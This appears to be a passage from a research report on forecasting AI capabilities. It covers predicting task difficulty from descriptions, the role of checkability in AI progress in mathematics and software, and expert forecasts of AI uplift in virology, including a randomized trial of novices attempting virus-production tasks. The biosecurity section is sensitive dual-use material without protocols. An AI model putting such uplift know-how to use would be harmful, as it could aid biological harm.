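If predictions and difficulties both follow a normal curve, correlations of 0.399 and 0.225 mean that the predictor orders about 64% and 58% of task pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Krsteski and Meyer counted the pairs directly in a slightly different version of the analysis, which had somewhat higher correlations. Their predictor ordered 68% correctly when similar tasks were in the training data and 60% on an unseen benchmark. At the 60% rate, a designer who ranked ten tasks for a new benchmark this way would get about 27 of the 45 pairs right.

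The 60% is an average over benchmarks, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, so the predictions were probably no better than guessing on some benchmarks. AI researchers' 2016 ranking did about as well, with 59% of pairs in the right order by December 2026, although the two sets of tasks have little in common.

Some of the difficulty the Rasch model measures has nothing to do with the work described. Krsteski and Meyer looked at two programming tasks for which their method had predicted almost the same, average difficulty. Agents succeeded at one 9% of the time, and an OpenAI audit had found that its instructions left out necessary information. They succeeded at the other 72% of the time, and the audit had found signs that models had seen it in training. Someone reading only the description couldn't detect either problem. Two cases don't show how common such problems are, but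 the audit found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 often-failed tasks it examined.

### Knowing the benchmark and knowing the task

A month earlier, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) had released a larger collection of results in *Messier*, covering 11,891 tasks from 30 benchmarks. They used embeddings of the task text to predict difficulty for 9,299 of these tasks. Predictions based only on the instructions had a rank correlation of 0.484 with actual difficulty, only slightly above the 0.465 achieved by giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark.

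Among tasks on the same benchmark, the correlation was 0.263. Adding the correct answer and descriptions of the environment and available actions raised it to 0.298. Most of the apparent success therefore came from recognizing the benchmark. Exposure scores may have benefited similarly, since they separate desk work from physical work well but do little to predict which desk tasks people will give to AI.

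The scoring rule also affects difficulty. One benchmark in the collection has 1,000 legal tasks with an average of about 60 checks each. Agents passed 29% of the checks on average, but passed every check in 0.17% of attempts. If passing half the checks had counted as success, they would have succeeded in 30% of attempts. The same task can therefore be nearly impossible or moderately hard depending on the scoring rule, which the task description may not mention.

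### Why a common accuracy measure can mislead

Many studies of this kind report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attempt had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

A predictor can get a high AUC without knowing anything about the tasks. Suppose a strong agent and a weak agent attempt the same ten tasks, and the strong one succeeds at eight and the weak one at two. The predictor gives every attempt by the strong agent an 80% chance and every attempt by the weak agent a 20% chance. There are 100 ways to pair one of the ten successes with one of the ten failures:

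| Success by | Failure by | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | Weak agent | 64 | 64 |
| Strong agent | Strong agent | 16 | 8 |
| Weak agent | Weak agent | 16 | 8 |
| Weak agent | Strong agent | 4 | 0 |

Ties earn half credit, so the AUC is 0.80. All of it comes from knowing which agent is better.

Krsteski and Meyer found the same effect in their data. When they gave every task the same difficulty, the AUC was 0.715. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty raised it to 0.806, although these averages cannot rank tasks within a benchmark. Even difficulties fitted to the actual results reached only 0.937. A method that has learned nothing about individual tasks can thus reach an AUC of 0.8, so that score is hard to interpret unless the study also reports what a predictor without such knowledge would score.

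### Coding tasks

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) did report such a baseline in *Agent Psychometrics*. They predicted which agents would succeed at which tasks on four coding benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 graded each task on features such as how complex the fix was, how much specialized knowledge it needed and how easy the result was to verify. A linear formula then turned the grades into a predicted difficulty.

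In the table, the baseline uses only each agent's average success rate. The last column uses difficulties fitted to the actual results, so it is an upper limit on the method's performance.

| Benchmark | Baseline AUC | Problem statement only | With tests, solution and existing code | Fitted to results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.845 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.918 |
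| GSO | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.774 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.799 | 0.932 |

Predictions that used all the material covered 28% to 56% of the distance from the baseline to the maximum. The problem statement alone improved predictions on three benchmarks but not on GSO, where an agent has to make a program run nearly as fast as an expert's version. The difficulty of a GSO task depends on what the expert did, and the biggest improvement on GSO came from adding the expert's solution.

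Benchmark designers usually have a solution available, but a forecaster asking when AI will solve an open problem does not. The problem-statement column is therefore the relevant one for the forecaster, though even those results come from predictors trained on other tasks from the same benchmark.

Ge and colleagues also made predictions for a benchmark that was absent from the training data, though they still used the solutions and tests. Their best AUC was 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro (baseline 0.571) and 0.743 on GSO (baseline 0.637). They recommend treating such predictions as a coarse first estimate.

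### Asking people and models directly

A simpler method, asking people how hard a task looks, works poorly for AI systems. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared several human measures of difficulty with difficulty estimated from language models' answers. The measures included experts' ratings of questions as easy, medium or hard, and most correlated only weakly with difficulty for the models. Longer answers did not generally indicate harder questions either. *RIDE* (2025) found a similar mismatch in competition mathematics, using answers from 35 models.

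Language models do not reliably estimate how hard people find a question. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) had models rate the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test. GPT-4.1 agreed best with the actual difficulty levels, scoring 0.578 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The more capable GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate the difficulty. A stronger model may therefore be worse at estimating difficulty for people.

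A model might be better at judging its own chances. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, asked 12 models to answer questions from 38 kinds of task and then rate, among other things, their confidence, their ability and the effort involved. Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted mistakes better than ratings of confidence did. Effort was most informative for reasoning, while confidence and ability were more informative for recalling facts. Mistakes were easier to predict on recall than on multi-step reasoning.

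Those ratings came after the model had answered, which is too late for a forecast. In a second experiment, Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models decline hard questions before attempting them. The table shows the percentage of attempted questions that the models answered correctly.

| Model | Had to answer everything | Could decline | Considered effort, ability and confidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
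| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 32.2% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 53.2% |

Claude and DeepSeek predicted to some extent which questions they would get wrong, though more than half of Claude's answers to the questions it did not decline were wrong. The ratings Gemini gave before answering were also informative, but they had little effect on which questions it declined.

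### Rating what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rated each task on 18 scales instead of giving it a single difficulty. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it contains. The amount of work matters because ten easy additions are harder to get entirely right than one. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, with written criteria and examples for each level.

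For example, a classic psychology test in which the test-taker must say where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away may rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 2 on a scale will probably fail a question rated 4 on it, and the ratings show which ability is too low, which a Rasch difficulty does not.

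A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict success from the ratings and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess. The average AUC, weighted towards the more accurate models, was 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained directly on the question text did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones, at 0.79.

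Each program covers only one model, so differences in ability between models cannot inflate these scores. A constant prediction would score 0.5. The scores still aren't comparable with Krsteski and Meyer's results, because Zhou and colleagues pooled questions from different benchmarks, which lets a program improve its score by recognizing questions from an easy benchmark. Their questions were also mostly exam-style, with nearly everything a solver needs in the text, whereas an agent working on a large software project has to discover much of the problem as it goes.

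Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web page about the same research, reports that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure matches GPT-4o's AUC on familiar tasks (0.88), but an AUC is not the percentage of correct predictions, and GPT-4o's AUC on new tasks was 0.85.

Predictions were less accurate for new benchmarks than for familiar tasks, mainly for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. The AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for others. Zhou and colleagues suggest this happened because the benchmarks contained too few questions that were hard for the best models (o1 answered 84% correctly) and did not cover enough combinations of demands. Both problems would matter more for later and stronger models.

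### Predicting a score before the benchmark exists

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) predicted average scores on whole benchmarks. They collected 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from published papers and wrote a description of each test, leaving out its name and all results. Other models then predicted each score on a scale from 0 to 100.

GPT-5 made the best predictions, with an average error of 14.8 points on results from 2025. Guessing the overall average every time would have given an error of 23.0. To rule out memorization of published results, Park and colleagues also tested it on 79 results from papers that had just appeared. Its error there was 15.0, against 25.5 for guessing the average. GPT-5 also ranked parts of the same benchmark, under otherwise identical conditions, much better than chance, especially when the actual scores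 were far apart.

Seven doctoral students in the field made 140 predictions from the same kind of description. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always guessing the set's average score. This was a small pilot, but it suggests that even people who know language models well can tell little about a score from a description.

In 34 of its 100 worst predictions, GPT-5 stayed too close to the score that random guessing would produce, and in 32 it underestimated how errors add up over several dependent steps. When Park and colleagues increased the number of answer options in a description, GPT-5 consistently predicted lower scores, with an average drop of 15.6 points from the fewest options to the most. This is sensible, but they did not check whether actual scores would fall by the same amount.

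GPT-5 was released more than a year after the two models whose scores it predicted, and its training data probably included a lot about their strengths and weaknesses. Predicting GPT-4o's score on a new test is easier than predicting the score of a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Ranking tasks for agents that do not exist yet

None of these studies tested whether task descriptions can be used to predict which tasks a later model will master first. Krsteski and Meyer held out tasks or whole benchmarks but pooled agents from 2023 to 2026, so the difficulties they predicted are averages over existing agents. Ge and colleagues could predict results for a new combination of model and scaffold, but only if they already had results for both the model and the scaffold. Zhou and colleagues could make predictions for a new model only after running it on their questions.

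This matters more because different kinds of progress help with different tasks, as Zhou and colleagues found. Larger models mainly knew more, while models trained to reason in writing improved most at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. A logic puzzle that was harder than a history question for one generation of models can therefore be easier for the next, even though neither task's description has changed. If every agent found tasks hard in the same order, as the Rasch model assumes, better agents would move up the same list, and a ranking based on today's agents would also predict the order in which future agents master the tasks.

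The Rasch model is also least informative about tasks that no agent has solved, which are the ones that matter most to a forecaster. If the same agents have attempted two tasks and always failed at both, the model gives both the same difficulty, even though one might need only a slightly better agent and the other a breakthrough. A predictor trained on these difficulties can learn what solved tasks have in common, but its training data doesn't show which unsolved task agents will solve next.

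A direct test would fit a predictor to results from agents released before a certain date, use it to rank the tasks that all of them had failed, and compare that ranking with the order in which later agents solved those tasks. Krsteski and Meyer recorded release dates for their agents, so their data could support a first attempt.

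## Checkable answers in mathematics and software

Ge and colleagues predicted which coding tasks AI agents would fail partly by grading how easy each result was to verify. Other researchers have based a whole taxonomy on that feature. They think AI improves fastest on checkable tasks, whose answers someone can verify quickly and with little effort, often with a program. A sudoku, for example, is hard to solve but easy to check, whereas anyone can invent a diet in a sentence but finding out whether it works takes years.

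### Why checking helps

Developers can train a model more easily when its answers are easy to check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described this as practice, and said the model must be able to start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic score for each (quoted in Willison, 2025). By December 2025, he considered this kind of training a major new stage in building language models (another post, quoted in Willison, 2025).

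This only works if some attempts at a problem score better than others. If every attempt fails outright, the model can't learn anything from the scores.

Checking also helps a finished model at work. Suppose each attempt at a problem has an independent probability *p* of success. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. An agent can pick out the correct answer if it has a reliable checker, but otherwise it has little basis for choosing among the 300 candidates. In practice, attempts are not independent, and a model that cannot generate a necessary idea may fail all 300 times.

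### Who stated it first

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gave a clear early statement of the taxonomy in July 2025. His "verifier's law" holds that a task is easier to train AI on the better it meets five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
4. The check closely tracks how good the solution really is.
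5. The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei predicted that AI would solve any solvable problem that meets all five within "the next few years".

Parts of the idea are older. In 2017 Brynjolfsson and Mitchell listed clear feedback among the things that make a task suitable for machine learning. But they also considered tasks less suitable if they required long chains of reasoning or provably correct answers, which would have implied that AI would acquire mathematical skills late. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, argued that unreliable AI is acceptable where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. This is advice about using AI and doesn't predict which skills it will gain.

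Karpathy's version came four months after Wei's. According to O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI*, he wrote that traditional software automates what people can specify, while the new kind automates what they can verify. The routine framework had classified tasks by whether a programmer could write down their rules. Karpathy's test doesn't require anyone to know the rules, and people can often apply it before a machine has attempted the task.

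By July 2025 AI was already good at programming and competition mathematics, so the law explained those successes in hindsight. Wei's evidence was that AI had solved most benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to check. But he also noted that benchmarks of tasks that are hard to check were unlikely to become popular, so there were few comparable scores for such tasks. The bolder part of his forecast was about problems nobody had solved.

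The word "solvable" makes that forecast hard to refute, because if a checkable problem stays unsolved, a defender of the law can say it was never solvable. Cook's example of easy checking is the mathematics behind internet encryption, where a computer can verify a solution in a split second but finding one is practically impossible.

### A factor of 20 in software

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considers programming tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and require no new ideas. Greenblatt estimated that AI's 50% time horizon on these tasks was about 20 times its horizon on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of about four, and now thought a factor of more than 100 was plausible.

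METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and multiplying that by 20 gives 240 hours, or six 40-hour weeks. Greenblatt's own range for March was a month to several years. He thought the horizon at a 90% success rate was far shorter. For tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, he estimated that the 50% horizon was a third to a half of METR's figure.

He explained the gap by separating three groups of tasks:

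- An agent can check its own work on some tasks while it is doing them.
- On others, developers can score the result during training or testing, but the agent cannot easily check it.
- The rest are hard for anyone to check.

Greenblatt thinks the gap between the first two groups is much larger than the gap between the last two. In the first group, an agent can write tests, run them, fix whatever fails and continue for weeks. A bad decision rarely ruins the project because a later test exposes it and the agent can correct it. LeCun's formula left out this recovery from errors. Many of METR's tasks probably belong to the second group, since a program scores the result but the agent may not have access to that program.

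Greenblatt gave AI agents two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 working years. After he spent an hour or two writing instructions, the agents did what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor and buggy. He also gave them an AI research problem that was easy to check but already well optimized. There they made only a few days to just over a week of progress, because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. Both kinds of work were checkable, so the need for ideas must account for some of the difficulty.

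The factor of 20 is one researcher's estimate from his own projects and a few demonstrations, and he did not name the two software projects. It is much less certain than METR's measurements. Still, he had predicted a smaller gap, so his surprise is some evidence that even people who expected checkability to matter had underestimated its effect.

### Mathematics from the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

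Mathematics makes it possible to test checkability alongside the older method of ranking tasks by how hard people find them. These are the main results in date order:

| Date | Result | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Five of six olympiad problems | Experts read the proofs |
| December 2025 | All twelve Putnam problems | Lean |
| May 2026 | Unit distance conjecture disproved | Mathematicians read the proof |
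| June 2026 | 87% to 88% on FrontierMath | A program compared the answers |
| July 2026 | Jacobian conjecture disproved | A short calculation |
| July 2026 | Perfect olympiad score | Official judges |
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem solved | Computer-checked proof |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis proved | Lean |
| November 2026 | Matrix multiplication exponent found | New proofs by outsiders, and Lean |

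Google's and OpenAI's models each scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Neither solved problem 6, which was also the hardest for the students. Five young contestants earned full marks, according to AFP's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025). Google's 2025 model worked within the students' limit of 4.5 hours. A year earlier, the company's system had solved four problems and needed two to three days of computing (AFP, 2025).

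In July 2026, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote earned all 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so (The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*).

Most FrontierMath problems take a specialist several hours, and the hardest, a separate set called Tier 4, take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the Tier 4 problems in autumn 2025. The best score on the easier tiers was about 41% at the end of that year. By June 2026 the gap had closed, with Claude Fable 5 scoring 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Part of the rise came from a revision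 that month, which corrected errors in 42% of the problems and raised every model's score.

In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that among *n* points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Claude Fable 5 had found. The conjecture says that if the Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map is a nonzero constant, the map has a polynomial inverse. A reader can verify the counterexample by computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. This is close to Wei's ideal of a solution that is hard to find and easy to check.

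The September proof showed that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen it. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

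On November 20 Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026). The first version had 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months, but the Lean community certified it the next day.

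Four days later, OpenAI completed a proof that multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 operations and no fewer, according to Maier's (2026) *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For *n* = 10,000, the schoolbook method needs about 10¹² multiplications, while *n*^2.25 is 10⁹, ignoring constant factors. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

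### Where the human order held

AI's progress in mathematics broadly followed the human order of difficulty. AI did well in competitions before it solved research problems with known answers, and it solved a well-known open problem before the most famous ones. But the intervals were very short. The unit distance result came ten months after olympiad gold, Navier–Stokes less than four months after that, and the Riemann hypothesis ten weeks later. In 2016, AI researchers' median forecast dates for the Putnam and for top theorems were 15 years apart.

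AI disproved the unit distance conjecture two months before it first got a perfect olympiad score. This apparent reversal of the expected order is due to the calendar, because there was no olympiad between July 2025 and July 2026.

A better test uses a fixed list of open problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that seemed among the hardest and most interesting still open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300. The models had to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. Astra solved five when given larger budgets and repeated attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total.

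Bloom notes that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved before were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques, which fits the order of difficulty for humans. Yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems on Bloom's list by October 29, less than three months after he compiled it. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month.

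Checkability could not have predicted which 17 of the 68 conjectures would be solved, because a computer can check a proof of any of them. The additional attempts also show that the problems varied in difficulty for a single model. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in only one of three. It failed every attempt at 56 others, each of which it tried two to five times.

A problem's importance is also an unreliable guide to its difficulty for AI. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release gave results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, 63% of them complete solutions. The 372 included 90 from an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems. OpenAI's system got results on at least 18% of the top-500 problems it tried, but on only about 8% of the others. Mathematicians may rank a problem highly because much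 else depends on it, which doesn't make it harder to solve.

People also revise their rankings after AI succeeds. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems, the group removed a problem in March 2026 after deciding that no solution to it would be worth publishing. AI had already produced a solution by then. Dreyfus had similarly moved checkers from one class to another. Epoch AI's decision may well have been right, but such changes make any ranking look more accurate than it was.

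### Checkability or investment

AI developers may simply have spent more on mathematics and software than on other fields. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and is so far the only buyer of Epoch AI's programs for checking solutions to open problems. Karpathy later added a second factor, "training attention", according to a summary on MarketNews.

Differences between companies support this explanation. Both fields are checkable, but Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had consistently been better at software than their overall level would suggest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reversed this pattern in September. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives it a record 170 on an index of mathematical ability, but it scored 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. These gaps are small, however, and because they compare AI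 models with one another, they don't show whether mathematics would have advanced faster than, say, event planning if companies had invested equally in both.

The unit distance result counts against a narrow version of the investment argument. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reported that the result came from a general-purpose OpenAI model not trained specifically for mathematics. But the model's general training could still have included a great many mathematics problems.

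The two explanations are also hard to separate because companies have good reason to invest where they can measure progress. A proper test would need a checkable field that companies ignored, or an uncheckable one in which they spent heavily. Board games come close to the first kind, because they meet all of Karpathy's requirements and AI companies have mostly moved on from them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) described a test of whether models learn from experience, in which AI could not master a complex board game. A model trained on that game might do much better.

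### Exceptions in both directions

Some highly checkable problems took a long time to solve. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. A computer can check a proposed 668-row Hadamard matrix almost instantly, yet nobody found one until August 2026, when a team of three people and Claude reported a solution. Wei's fifth condition may explain part of the delay, if a nearly correct grid gives little guidance on how to finish it.

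Laundry is a less serious exception. A camera could be used to check a folded shirt, but a robot can make far fewer attempts in a day than a program can. Wei attributed slower progress in the physical world to this difference in speed. Cotra's example of a birthday party also allows few attempts, and people would disagree about whether the party went well.

Fluent prose is the clearest exception among skills that AI acquired early despite being hard to check. There is no easy and reliable way to score an essay, yet GPT-4 could write a good high-school history essay in 2023, more than two years before AI solved a whole Putnam paper. Ranking those two tasks by checkability would have put them in the wrong order. Models learned to write by predicting the next word in a huge amount of human text. Karpathy's account allows for this, because he wrote that uncheckable skills have to come from generalization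 or imitation, but he called imitation a "weaker" method.

The taxonomy describes progress better from around 2025, when reinforcement learning became a major part of training, than before. Someone could defend it for the earlier period by counting next-word prediction as a checkable task, because the training text contains the right answer. But then any skill that people have recorded in enough detail would also count as checkable, and the taxonomy would no longer distinguish writing essays from solving equations.

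Even in mathematics, AI has produced results that machines could not check. Experts had to read the proofs from the 2025 olympiad and the unit distance result, and only 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof. Models may have learned to write sound proofs in ordinary language by practising on problems with checkable answers. If so, training on easily checked tasks could also improve AI at similar tasks that are harder to check, but the taxonomy has no rule for how far that benefit extends.

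### P versus NP

The most famous open problem in theoretical computer science is whether P, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, equals NP, the class whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly.

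The P versus NP problem was still open on December 3, 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026). The complexity theorists Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow both believe that P and NP differ, but they disagree about how soon a proof will come. Aaronson wrote on his blog on November 25, after a run of AI results in the field, that for the first time he felt a proof was "not far". Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), saw no good approach and repeated an old prediction that he would not live to see a proof "by man or machine".

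Aaronson is extending a trend, while Fortnow is judging the problem's difficulty. Checkability doesn't favor either view, because Lean could check a proof that P and NP differ just as it checked the Riemann hypothesis. Fortnow's reasoning resembles the argument that led Todd to underestimate AI's chances on the Millennium Prize problems. But a run of solved problems is also weak evidence about a problem that nobody has a promising approach to.

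Neither Fortnow nor Aaronson named another task for comparison, but Fortnow's view implies that a robot will probably fold ordinary laundry as fast as a shop employee before anyone proves that P and NP differ, while Aaronson's implies that the proof could easily come first.

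## Forecasts of biological and cyber capabilities

Governments and AI developers plan safeguards around forecasts of dangerous capabilities, meaning those that could contribute to severe harm, so errors in these forecasts can do damage. Many of the forecasts concern biology or cyberattacks. In biology, forecasters thought AI would take years longer than it did to match leading virologists on a written test, but they greatly overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. In cybersecurity, most of the known errors have been underestimates of how fast AI would advance.

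### A written test for virologists

*AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a paper from the pandemic-prevention organization SecureBio, describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio built to measure practical advice rather than textbook knowledge. Each of the test's 322 questions presents a laboratory problem, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Sixty-eight virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. It also left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

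To get a human score, SecureBio gave virologists only questions in the areas they had named as their strongest.

| Test-taker | Score | Share of virologists beaten on matched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, average | 22.1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |

The experts' low average partly reflects the scoring. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain that a test-taker must pick out every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. If every question had five statements and mistakes were independent, a score of 22.1% would mean judging about 74% of statements correctly, and o3's 43.8% would mean about 85%. The scoring therefore makes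 the real gap between o3 and the virologists look larger.

SecureBio interprets the result as a kind of wisdom of the crowd. The answer key records what several virologists agreed on. A language model has read scattered advice from hundreds of specialists, while each virologist knows mainly what their own laboratory does.

### Five years late

Before these scores came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median answer was after 2030. The institute and SecureBio gave human teams the same questions and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached a second capability from the survey,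 strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most of the experts had expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

AI was already good at this kind of work when the forecasters answered. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist, but nobody knew until SecureBio tested it later. A top team is a harder standard than a typical virologist working alone, so what the forecasters were predicting had not yet happened. Still, they probably had few past scores on the test to extrapolate from, and had to judge mainly from a description of the task. A task-difficulty taxonomy would be most useful in that situation, but the forecasters' sense of difficulty was wrong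 by more than five years.

The same survey asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how the answer would change if AI gained certain abilities:

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
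| The same, with two safeguards | 0.4% |

The two safeguards were measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing a model's restrictions, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA screen customers and orders.

The second and third estimates are hard to reconcile. The second assumes that AI does well on a written test, which is only a sign that it might help someone do dangerous work. The third assumes that AI does help, and helps half of all non-experts. The third estimate should therefore be at least as high as the second, but its median was slightly lower. With 46 experts, the difference may be noise, though it still suggests that they had no settled view of how a test score translates into what people can do in a laboratory.

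### Beginners in a laboratory

A randomized trial in the summer of 2025 measured that directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, four hours a day, on five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. They received safety training but no instruction in the tasks.

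The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks. Experts and superforecasters had predicted the result in a companion study.

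| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 27% | 12% |
| Number of people this implies | 21 | 9 |
| Actual number | 4 | 5 |
| Actual share | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The researchers had been even more optimistic when they planned the trial, assuming that 40.4% of participants would finish with AI models and 18.8% without. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the result more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. In the institute's 2022 tournament, experts were more accurate than superforecasters on tests of AI, so neither group is reliably better.

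### What nine finishers can show

The trial clearly refutes the 27% forecast. If each person with a language model had a 27% chance of finishing, a result as low as 4 out of 77 would have been extremely unlikely. The evidence against the 12% forecast is much weaker, because chance could easily explain why five people finished when nine were expected to.

The trial provides less evidence about uplift, the improvement in what people can do when they have an AI system. The forecasts imply that people with AI would be 2.25 times as likely to finish as people without it. Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large drop and the effect that forecasters expected. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is reasonable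 only if a doubling in the chance of finishing is not considered large.

The researchers also calculated how likely the trial was to detect an effect, given how few people finished. It had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing (the number who finish divided by the number who don't) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The forecasts imply that models would multiply the odds by about 2.7, so the trial might well have missed the effect even if the forecasts were right.

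The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Dividing four of the tasks into 22 steps gave more information. On 21 of those steps, the group with models had more people succeed. In an analysis designed after seeing the data, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The most reasonable conclusion is that models helped a little.

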